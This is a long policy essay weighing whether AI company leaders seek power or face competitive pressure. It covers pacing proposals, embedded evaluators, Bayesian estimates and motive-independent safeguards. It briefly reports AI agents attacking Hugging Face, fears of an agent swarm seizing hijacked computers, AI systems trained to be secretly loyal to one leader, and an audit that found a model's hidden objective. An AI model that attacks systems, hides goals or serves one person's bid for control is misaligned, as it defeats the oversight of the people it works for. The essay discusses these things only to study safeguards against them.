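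Restraint is most revealing when it is hard, since almost anyone can delay a product in a good quarter. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that the whole industry improve its models more slowly. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

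Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei compared this access to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

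Amodei gave up nothing by proposing the second and third steps, which would also bind his rivals if they ever came about. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leader who wanted to win could happily propose that, and might even prefer it, because limiting everyone's pace tends to preserve the existing order, and Anthropic was near the top. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thought it would be hard for anyone else to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. He reports that China's *Global Times* saw the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies".

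Alberto nevertheless thinks Amodei is mostly honest, because he called for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. Others called the essay a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Outlook India found no evidence that Amodei had timed it for the sale, or that it had hurt investors' confidence. If it did no such harm, Amodei may have been sincere, but he sacrificed little by publishing it.

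Offering outside evaluators access to a company is different, because they may find something embarrassing and publish it. How much the offer reveals depends on its terms.

Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Axios had reported in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, so he was not simply following Amodei. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing. Accounts of Google DeepMind's position conflict. Alberto says Hassabis supported the proposal, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* also lists his company among the supporters, but Outlook India says the company did not endorse a slowdown and that Google's leaders still emphasised acceleration.

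Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. He probably meant it, since his answer won him no favor with worried members of the public. But it doesn't show greater ambition, because a company that is behind has as much reason to oppose a limit on the pace as a company in front has to support one.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did about evaluators

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had begun work inside the company. OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which also involves METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describe the terms. Apollo Research and Transluce, two of OpenAI's other assessors, described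 their roles in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Main evaluators | Six METR employees, with office space and company computers | Six people from Apollo for four months, a Transluce team for six weeks, and staff from METR and Goodfire |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Separate limits for each task, with no access to internal Slack messages |
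| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Assessors can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before they have any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

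Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that it does not meet Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

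The promise was easier for Anthropic to keep than for OpenAI, so the companies' conduct doesn't establish that Amodei meant what he said and Altman didn't. Amodei had written the promise himself, and METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. Altman adopted a rival's promise while his company was under investigation for the Hugging Face attack, and by the time OpenAI announced its programme, California was suing. Lawyers would have urged any chief executive in that position to limit what outsiders could see. OpenAI also dismissed three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outside investigators of the attack. Korbak, who knew the work well but also had a grievance, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon.

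Anthropic's opening terms were not generous either. Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, said that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, in September, was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with it. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. For Anthropic that would be about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, too little to distinguish a devoted leader from one who wants good publicity.

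### What openness cost Anthropic

A better test came on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when METR published its findings from 11 weeks with the company's internal data. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI itself had caused most of the acceleration. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

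A chief executive who cared only about a successful share sale had good reason to keep METR out until December, so letting it publish is some evidence against that motive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) weakens that evidence by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes two reasons from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder: the details were commercially sensitive, and they could have shown other companies how to go faster. A leader worried about safety would care about the second reason and one who wanted to win would care about both, so we can't tell from the redactions which kind of leader made them. McCandlish also said that the study had begun well before Amodei's pledge and was separate from it.

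The report makes Amodei look inconsistent because his company was accelerating while he asked everyone to slow down. But most of the acceleration came before his essay, and he had never promised to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus the same way. By his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Apart from the pauses that followed accidents, there is little sign that any leading company slowed down because of Amodei's call. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November.

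### Spending on computing

Cowen suggests ignoring what the companies say and watching what they spend on computing. At first sight, Anthropic's spending supports his view. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 10 November filing listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with some payments running to 2045. It also mentions a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators that Anthropic reportedly reached in late September, a few weeks after Amodei asked the industry to slow down.

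But much of the $900.9 billion isn't firm. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put future leases at $417 billion, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that the total could nearly double if it includes contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned. The company has to pay the $417 billion whatever happens to its business, so continuing to pay is weak evidence of what Amodei wants now. He has more freedom over the other $480 billion or so. If he let a large part of it lapse while his rivals kept buying, that would be strong evidence that he was willing to fall behind.

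Spending on chips is also an imperfect measure of how fast a company's models improve. Anthropic needs computing to serve its customers and do safety research, so a company could keep spending while limiting how fast its models improve. METR was confident that the faster progress did not come from faster growth in the computing used for training, so a company could also speed up without increasing its spending more quickly.

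Cowen's variable is weak evidence of character, but it still helps predict whether the race will continue, which is mainly what he wants to explain.

### Saying no to the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demands in February 2026 more clearly harmed the company. The Pentagon had threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, and did so in March. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) notes that the government usually keeps this label for companies tied to hostile states. A California judge called the administration's action unlawful retaliation in August, but a divided appeals court upheld a separate designation in September.

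This is good evidence that Amodei cared about something more than government contracts, but that could have been either principle or control. Someone who wanted control would also hate to let a ministry decide how his product may be used. The refusal may also have brought Anthropic some benefits, such as the loyalty of its staff.

OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon is weak evidence against Altman. Most suppliers would have taken the business, and OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits.

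### What the founders of OpenAI wrote in private

Private records can be more useful than public statements because their writers were not trying to impress the public. The best-known examples in this field date from 2017, when OpenAI was a small non-profit and its founders were negotiating over a company that could raise more money.

On 20 September 2017, Ilya Sutskever, then the research director, wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and Greg Brockman. He told Musk that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. Musk had said he did not want this, but Sutskever thought the negotiation had shown otherwise. Musk had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, though he said he hated the job. Sutskever told Altman that he and Brockman did not understand why Altman cared so much about the title of chief executive,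 and added, "Your stated reasons have changed". He asked whether AGI was truly Altman's main motivation and how it fitted his political goals.

Musk replied he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying. Altman said he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit.

Sutskever and Brockman compared what Musk and Altman each said he wanted with the terms he asked for, as an outside assessor would like to do, and they had watched the negotiation themselves. Musk's conduct is more revealing because he preferred to withdraw his money rather than fund a company he might not control. But he also feared that Hassabis would become a dictator through AGI, so he may have believed that only he could prevent that. Altman's changing reasons are suspicious, though reasons can also change because the proposal has changed.

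Musk sued in 2024, and the case produced more evidence. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever discussed a 52-page memo he had written for OpenAI's board before it dismissed Altman in 2023. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever said that many of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, another senior executive, so treating the two of them as separate witnesses may count some of the same evidence twice. In January 2026, the court unsealed parts of Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he asked what would take him to $1 billion and hoped to get free of Musk. So one of the two people who had questioned the others' motives had mixed motives himself. OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts and accusing Musk's side of leaving out the context.

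Lawsuits produce a biased sample of such records because lawyers search for whatever hurts the other side and quote the worst lines. Suppose a leader with no special ambition has written 100,000 messages, and one in 10,000 sounds hungry for power. The lawyers will find about ten. If an ambitious leader writes such messages three times as often, they will find about 30. Either number is enough for a court filing, so the existence of a few damning messages has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Their frequency would be more informative, but outsiders never see the whole archive.

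People who end up in court also look worse than those who don't, because lawsuits can make their private files public. Amodei and Hassabis have not faced a comparable lawsuit over how they came to lead their companies. If an assessor compares Altman's unsealed files with Amodei's polished essays, the differences will reflect the type of record as much as the men themselves.

### A worked estimate

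Bayes' rule combines the evidence from several acts into one estimate by multiplying the odds of an explanation by the likelihood ratio of each new act.

An assessor is judging the motives of a hypothetical chief executive of an AI company. Based on what is known about people in such posts, the assessor starts with a 30% chance (odds of 3 to 7) that personal ambition is her main motive. She then keeps a majority of the votes, buys a lot of computing power, and leaves office at the end of a fixed term, which none of her rivals does.

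| Act | Probability if ambitious | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps majority votes | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Buys computing | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 40% |
| Leaves at a fixed term | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 15% |

Among 1,000 leaders like her, 300 would be ambitious. About 257 of the ambitious leaders and 378 of the others would keep their votes and buy computing, so about 40% of the leaders who do both are ambitious. If 10% of those 257 and 40% of those 378 then leave on time, about 26 ambitious leaders and 151 others will have done all three, which makes about 15% of that group ambitious.

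Buying computing barely changed the estimate, however much she spent. Her departure changed it a great deal, but only on the assumption that few ambitious leaders would leave, and some would do so for show. Vladimir Putin gave up the Russian presidency in 2008, when he reached the limit of two consecutive terms, became prime minister under an ally, and returned as president in 2012. The invented chief executive still has a majority of the votes, so she could choose her successor and dismiss him later. If 30% of ambitious leaders would stage an exit like hers, the ratio is 0.75 and the estimate falls only from 40% to 34%. As public admiration for leaders who step down grows, more of the ambitious ones will stage an exit. The assessor should probably stay near 34% until the executive gives up her voting majority too.

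All these probabilities are judgements, and the starting estimate matters as much as anything she does.

| Starting estimate | After votes and computing | After a departure that few ambitious leaders would imitate | After a departure that 30% would stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 4% | 12% |
| 30% | 40% | 15% | 34% |
| 50% | 61% | 28% | 54% |

Two careful people can therefore watch the same chief executive leave and reach estimates of 4% and 54%. If they write the numbers down, they will see whether they disagree about her, about such leaders in general, or about how easy the exit was to fake, though this won't make them agree.

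Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the acts are independent once we know the motive, which is often false. Suppose the chief executive has three separate provisions that protect her control, each with a ratio of 1.5. Counting all three would raise the estimate from 30% to 59%. But if her lawyers offered them as a single package, anyone who took one would have taken the others, so they should count as one act and raise the estimate only to 39%.

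The rule also needs a list of explanations that separates people who would behave differently, which "not ambitious" fails to do. Suppose the 70% consists of 30% for convinced leaders, who believe that power is safest in their own hands, and 40% for leaders who mostly respond to pressure. Suppose also that convinced leaders behave like ambitious ones, keeping their votes 90% of the time and leaving on time only 10% of the time. To match the averages in the first table, leaders under pressure must then keep their votes 37.5% of the time and leave on time 62.5% of the time. After the chief executive has kept her votes and bought computing, the estimate for ambition is 40%, as before. But after she leaves, it falls to 19% instead of 15%, with 18% for conviction and 63% for pressure. It falls less because most of the unambitious leaders who keep their votes are convinced ones, who rarely leave.

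Real people don't fit neatly into any of these groups. A founder may fear his rivals, trust his own judgment too much and enjoy being in charge, all at once. If the assumptions are right, an estimate of 19% means that ambition is the main motive of about one in five leaders who would have done the same things, not that it makes up 19% of this founder's motivation.

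## Choose safeguards when the cause is uncertain

After weighing all the evidence, a board may still see about a one-in-three chance that its chief executive mainly wants power. It could replace her, try to reduce the pressure on her, or restrict what anyone in her post can do. If the board has misjudged the cause of her behavior, replacing her or easing the pressure may achieve little or even make things worse.

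### Match the remedy to the cause

| Suspected cause | Remedy | What can happen if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's own motives | Vet candidates, remove the leader, or limit one person's control | The successor meets the same pressures and does much the same |
| Rivals | Agree joint limits and let outsiders verify them | An ambitious leader cheats, or uses the limits to keep competitors out |
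| Investors | Change the directors' duties, or change who holds the votes | A leader who wanted control has fewer people to answer to |
| Fear of leaving office | Guarantee a safe retirement | A ruler who loves power takes the guarantee and stays, or rules through an ally |

Replacing a leader may achieve little, as Boeing's experience suggests. Its board dismissed Dennis Muilenburg as chief executive in December 2019, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. In January 2024, under his successor David Calhoun, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that the bolts that should have held it in place were missing. Calhoun had sat on Boeing's board for years, so he may have shared his predecessor's priorities. But he also faced the same impatient airlines and competition from Airbus.

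Vetting leaders can help even if it isn't very accurate. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates for a post mainly want power. After interviewing former colleagues, a board rejects 60% of those 30 and wrongly rejects 20% of the other 70. That leaves 12 power-seekers and 56 others, so the share of power-seekers falls from 30% to about 18%. No board vets a founder before he starts a company, though. Many countries require a regulator to approve the people who run a bank, and a legislature could demand the same for AI companies if it trusted the regulator to judge character. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists putting responsible people in charge and preventing extreme concentrations of power as separate tasks. The board in the example would need both, because about 18% of the remaining candidates would still mainly want power.

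Joint limits need verification because some signatories will cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A government that believed Soviet leaders were acting only out of fear of American weapons would have expected them to end their programme once America ended its own.

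A company can reduce investors' control by giving its directors a duty to the public or by giving votes to a trust or a foundation, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done in different ways. But if the founder was the reckless one, the investors may have been the only people able to restrain him.

Secure exits have a similar weakness. Boris Yeltsin resigned as Russia's president on 31 December 1999, and on the same day Vladimir Putin, the successor he had chosen, signed a decree protecting him from prosecution. The promise of protection may have made it easier for Yeltsin to leave. But a ruler who wants such a promise has a strong reason to pick his own successor, which gives a retiring president a lot of power.

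Research on ordinary workplaces also suggests that a remedy for one kind of cause will usually leave others in place. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) pooled more than 30 years of studies of unethical choices at work and found that individuals (the apples), the decisions they faced (the cases) and their organisations (the barrels) all mattered. Manipulative people made more unethical choices, as did people who thought outside forces controlled their lives. People made fewer such choices when the harm would be serious, and more when they worked in organisations where everyone looked out for themselves.

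Their result on codes of conduct matters most for choosing safeguards. After they accounted for other features of the organisation, having a code made no detectable difference, but enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices. The findings are mostly correlations, and they may not apply to the heads of large companies because many participants were students or employees answering questions about imaginary situations.

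### When the wrong remedy makes things worse

A wrong diagnosis can do more harm than doing nothing. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis compared two models of how conflicts start. In the deterrence model, an aggressor demands more because earlier concessions have convinced him that his opponent is weak. In the spiral model, two frightened states threaten each other, each expecting the other to back down, and both become more hostile.

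The models lead to opposite advice. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on them, carrots are safer if the opponent is frightened, and sticks are safer if he is an aggressor. Good Authority, a political science site, gives the classic example of a failure of deterrence. At Munich in 1938, Neville Chamberlain hoped that a compromise over the Sudetenland would satisfy Hitler, but it convinced Hitler that Britain would not fight for its allies. Jervis did not think either model was right in general, since firmness provokes a frightened rival and reassurance encourages an aggressor.

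Suppose a government suspects that the head of an AI company wants to dominate the industry, so it threatens to cut off his supply of chips. If he was racing only because he feared a competitor, he now has another reason to hurry and a good reason to hide what he is doing. His defiance will look like the ambition the government suspected. Suppose instead that the government assumes he is afraid and offers him guaranteed contracts if he slows down. If he is ambitious, he will take the contracts and ask for more. The government will then find it harder to deter him because, according to the MIT notes, an opponent who has won concessions may dismiss later threats.

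Leaders can learn what kind of opponent they face by starting with small steps and watching the response. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) analysed a version of the security dilemma in which two sides meet repeatedly. In their model, the sides can gradually learn about each other, but they can also fall into spirals, traps and cycles of conflict because each sees the other's actions imperfectly.

A government can also be both firm and reassuring if it directs its firmness at a particular act. It could announce that it will punish any company that trains a system above a certain limit and inspect every company equally. The threat of punishment would deter a leader who wants to win, and the inspections would reassure one who only fears that his rivals are cheating.

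### Compare the expected harm

A board or a legislature that can't settle the cause can still compare remedies. Suppose a leader's conduct will do 100 units of harm if nobody acts. Replacing the leader would leave 20 units if the cause is personal but 95 if it is situational. A joint limit on all the competitors would leave 80 if the cause is personal and 30 if it is situational. Capping the control that any leader may have and letting outsiders inspect the company would leave 45 either way.

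If *p* is the probability that the cause is personal, the expected harm is 95 − 75*p* after replacing the leader and 30 + 50*p* after a joint limit.

| Remedy | Cause is personal | Cause is situational | Expected harm if *p* is 20% | Expected harm if *p* is 50% | Expected harm if *p* is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the leader | 20 | 95 | 80 | 57.5 | 35 |
| Joint limit | 80 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
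| Cap with inspection | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The cap is better than the joint limit when *p* is above 30%, and better than replacing the leader when *p* is below about 67%, although it is never the best remedy for someone who knows the cause. Two directors who put *p* at 34% and 54% can therefore both vote for the cap without agreeing about the leader.

The range depends on how well the cap works. Without the cap, the hardest case is a *p* of 52%, where replacing the leader and limiting everyone both leave 56 units. A cap that left 60 units would never be the best choice, so supporters of inspection and shared control have to show that these work reasonably well.

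The best safeguard also depends on what counts as a personal cause. In the earlier three-way estimate for an invented chief executive, ambition was 19% likely, conviction 18% and pressure 63%. If only ambition counts as personal, a joint limit is best, with an expected harm of 39.5. But a leader convinced that power is safest in her own hands would try to get round a joint limit, just as an ambitious one would, and replacing her would also help. If conviction counts too, *p* is 37% and the cap is best.

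The example assumes that the cause is either the person or the position, but both can play a part. If both were necessary, the board can solve the problem by replacing the leader or easing the pressure, whichever is easier. If either would have been enough alone, neither remedy works by itself, and the case for a cap is stronger.

Further investigation is still worthwhile. At a *p* of 50%, a board that learned the true cause would expect 25 units of harm, because it would replace the leader in half the cases (20 units) and seek a joint limit in the others (30 units). That is 20 units less harm than under the cap. The board can impose the cap now and keep investigating, and inspectors inside the company would probably help it identify the cause.

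### Design the rules as if the leader were a knave

A motive-independent safeguard limits harm whether the leader is ambitious or merely under pressure. The philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument for such safeguards in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). He held that when people design a constitution, "every man must be supposed a knave" who acts only for private gain. He didn't believe that everyone was a knave, and he admitted it was strange for a maxim to be true in politics and false in fact.

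He argued that this was because people behave worse in groups. A man acting alone cares what others think of him, but when he acts for a party he can count on its approval for whatever serves it, so he soon learns to ignore his opponents. And if most members of an assembly follow their own interests, the assembly acts as if all of them did. Much the same could happen at a company whose employees all believe that the world will be safer if they win.

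James Madison applied similar reasoning to the American constitution in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788). "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and since men also do the governing, a government has to control itself as well as the people. He proposed giving each branch the means and the personal motives to resist the others. He wanted to use ambition rather than remove it, so that ambitious legislators would defend the legislature against an ambitious president. That depends on legislators caring about the legislature's power, and Moe and Howell found much later that most of them care more about their own districts.

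One reason to assume the worst is that a safeguard can be worthwhile even when the leader is probably honest. Suppose that inspecting a company imposes a burden of 2 units whoever runs it, and prevents 50 units of harm if its leader is a knave. Inspection is then worthwhile if the chance of a knave is above 4%, so it can be justified without accusing the leader of anything.

### What distrust can cost

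This calculation leaves out the possibility that distrusting honest people makes them behave worse. The economist Bruno Frey argued in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that laws that treat citizens as cheats make them less willing to do the right thing unprompted. He pointed to Switzerland, where people evaded less tax in cantons that gave them more say in political decisions. The cantons also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

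Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the idea in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They gave one student, the agent, 120 points. The agent could pass any number of them to another student, the principal, who received two points for each one passed. Before the agent decided, the principal chose whether to require a minimum. When the principal could require 10 points, agents passed an average of 17.5 if the principal did so and 23.0 if not. Requiring the minimum therefore left principals with an average of 35 points instead of 46.

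Requiring agents to give at least 20 made little difference to the average, because selfish agents had to give more while generous ones gave less. So weak controls may be the worst kind, since they offend decent people without doing much to restrain the others.

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the weaker controls with 476 students. They also found that some agents gave less when the principal controlled them, but usually not by enough to make control a mistake. Falk and Kosfeld's agents gave more when the minimum of 10 came from the rules of the experiment than when the principal chose to impose it. Agents seem to have resented the principal's distrust more than the limit. If leaders react the same way, a legislature should write the rule before anyone is under suspicion and apply it to every company, because a chief executive will probably resent an inspection more if her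 board invents it just for her.

If inspecting an honest leader also loses 10 units of goodwill, the chance of a knave above which inspection is worthwhile rises from 4% to 20%. The threshold falls again for a chief executive who could cause a disaster, because far more than 50 units are at risk.

### Promises that nobody enforces

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence looks like a safeguard that doesn't depend on leaders' motives, because all six companies made the same commitments. It calls for controls, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

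An ambitious leader could accept all of this. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, so he can hire an auditor who suits him. He will also help write the standards, because the companies are to agree on them at their own meetings. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the directors who sit on the committee. The accord also does little for a frightened leader, who can't tell whether his rivals' auditors are strict and so has no more reason than before to slow down. The accord resembles the codes of conduct that, in the meta-analysis, made no difference because nobody enforced them.

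The accord may still be useful as a first draft. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a concession that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did that, it could begin with existing auditors and committees.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed such a law himself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives five principles for it, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the details:

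1. Companies must assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it, when they start to use it internally and when they release it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a third party that the government has authorised, must test and audit the models. The authorities can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators must have access close to that of an employee.
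4. A company must wait about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency can extend the wait.
5. Once a model reaches a certain level of capability, it must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can halt its training or release.

Federal law would be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. A company that obeyed it would still be liable for damage caused by its own carelessness.

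These principles do much better than the accord because a leader could not opt out of them. The waiting period, for example, would slow down a leader who wants to win, and it would help one who races out of fear, who would know that his rivals had to wait too.

But somebody has to check what each company does during the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on its own models, with an exception for safety and security work. A chief executive who wanted to evade such a rule could label almost any research as safety work, since making a model more reliable often makes it more useful too. Inspectors would need to see which projects were using the model, and for what.

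Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the plan but doubts that the audits and risk reports would effectively constrain companies. He thinks a company could technically comply with the law by filing a report that reveals little. By his account, Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to comply with California's law and another that it takes more seriously. He also says the evaluators now inside the companies have less access than Amodei and Altman promised.

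Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further. Their bill would ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would also apply regardless of a leader's motives, but it would need inspectors as good as those in Amodei's plan to decide which systems are too powerful.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no accident had prompted the delay, and that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than Amodei's September essay, which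 required almost no sacrifice from him. But six weeks is a short time, and a leader who wanted to shape the coming law might accept that delay in order to be taken seriously.

### Why a sincere leader should not set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, thinks sincerity matters less than people suppose. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responds to Amodei's September essay. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale, and he expects the essay's proposals to change whenever they get in the company's way. He thinks even an industry with well-meaning leaders should not shape its own regulation.

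Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, whose presence the government requires and backs with the threat of heavy fines. A voluntary evaluator has neither advantage. If she earns a fifth of what the employees beside her earn for similar work, she will eventually apply for a job at the company. If she earns as much as they do, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf instead compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

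METR criticised Anthropic's risk report just before the share sale, which is some evidence against the bleakest version of Karpf's argument. But Anthropic had chosen to give METR access. Karpf's argument is about what happens once an evaluator's findings could cost a company a lot of money, and one embarrassing report doesn't settle that.

The November principles meet part of his objection, because the government would now require the evaluators and could block a model. But the head of a leading company still drafted them. Karpf complains that Amodei has always asked for regulation that favours Anthropic, such as tests that it already runs. This complaint applies less to the waiting period than to the tests. The company that relies most on AI to build AI would lose the most from a waiting period, and Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on using AI this way.

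### How joint limits can protect the firms that agree to them

Suppose the leading company is 180 days ahead of a newcomer, the two otherwise work at the same speed, and a law requires a 75-day wait before each new generation of models. If both companies have to wait, the leader stays 180 days ahead. If only a company at the frontier has to wait, the leader loses 75 days with each generation until the newcomer catches up during the third, and from then on both have to wait.

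Limiting only the frontier therefore restricts competition less. It should also be acceptable to a leader who wants only safety, if he trusts the inspectors to apply the same rule to any company that reaches the frontier later. A leader who supports a limit only if it also binds the companies behind him may worry that they will be careless, or he may want to keep his lead.

A framework that Anthropic published earlier in 2026 would exempt small companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The regulator would review these thresholds at least once a year. The exemption addresses the worry that paperwork would overwhelm start-ups, but it doesn't fully answer an objection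 from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, whom Freedom Bunker quotes. He objects that the few companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut others out. A start-up that grew past the thresholds would have to follow rules that its largest competitors had designed for themselves.

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei acknowledging that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. In return for an exemption, a government could set the limit itself after hearing from companies outside the agreement, and give the limit an expiry date so that the incumbents have to make their case again every few years.

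### Safeguards against the people at the top

A government with the power to block an AI model could abuse that power. Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about making the officials with this power trustworthy. Hume's maxim applies to officials too. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wanted to limit this power to four kinds of risk, with protection against political favouritism. His company has reason to want that protection, since the Trump administration punished it for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Such punishment would be harder if courts could review decisions quickly and the agency published its tests in advance.

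*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies the same suspicion to company chiefs, heads of state and military officials. It examines how a small group could seize control of a country using AI that surpasses human experts. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. AI systems that replaced those people might obey one person. Leaders might also train systems to be secretly loyal to them, or keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

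They make no claim about how common ambitious leaders are, and their argument doesn't depend on it. Someone might seize power for personal glory, for an ideology, or because he believes a catastrophe would follow if he didn't. They think such a person would most likely start out wanting much less. Their proposals are therefore a good example of safeguards that don't depend on a leader's motive.

They propose three kinds of safeguards. First, developers and governments should write rules for the legitimate use of AI. These could require AI systems to follow the law and prohibit any one person from commanding enough military systems to stage a coup. Companies should then enforce the rules technically, using security that works even against their own senior executives and audits for hidden loyalties. Finally, several groups should share information, authority and access to the most capable systems,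 so that no one can gain an overwhelming advantage unnoticed.

What evaluators can find depends on the access they are given. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams examined a model that had deliberately been given a hidden objective. The teams that could study its training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. An inspector who can test only a company's finished products might miss what a dishonest leader wanted to hide.

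Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove the safeguards before attempting a takeover. But they argue that one person can't remove some safeguards alone, such as a contract between a company and a government, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also expect many leaders to be opportunists. Suppose that among 100 leaders, one would plan a takeover whatever the obstacles and nine would attempt one only if it were easy. A safeguard that the determined leader could dismantle would still stop the nine opportunists.

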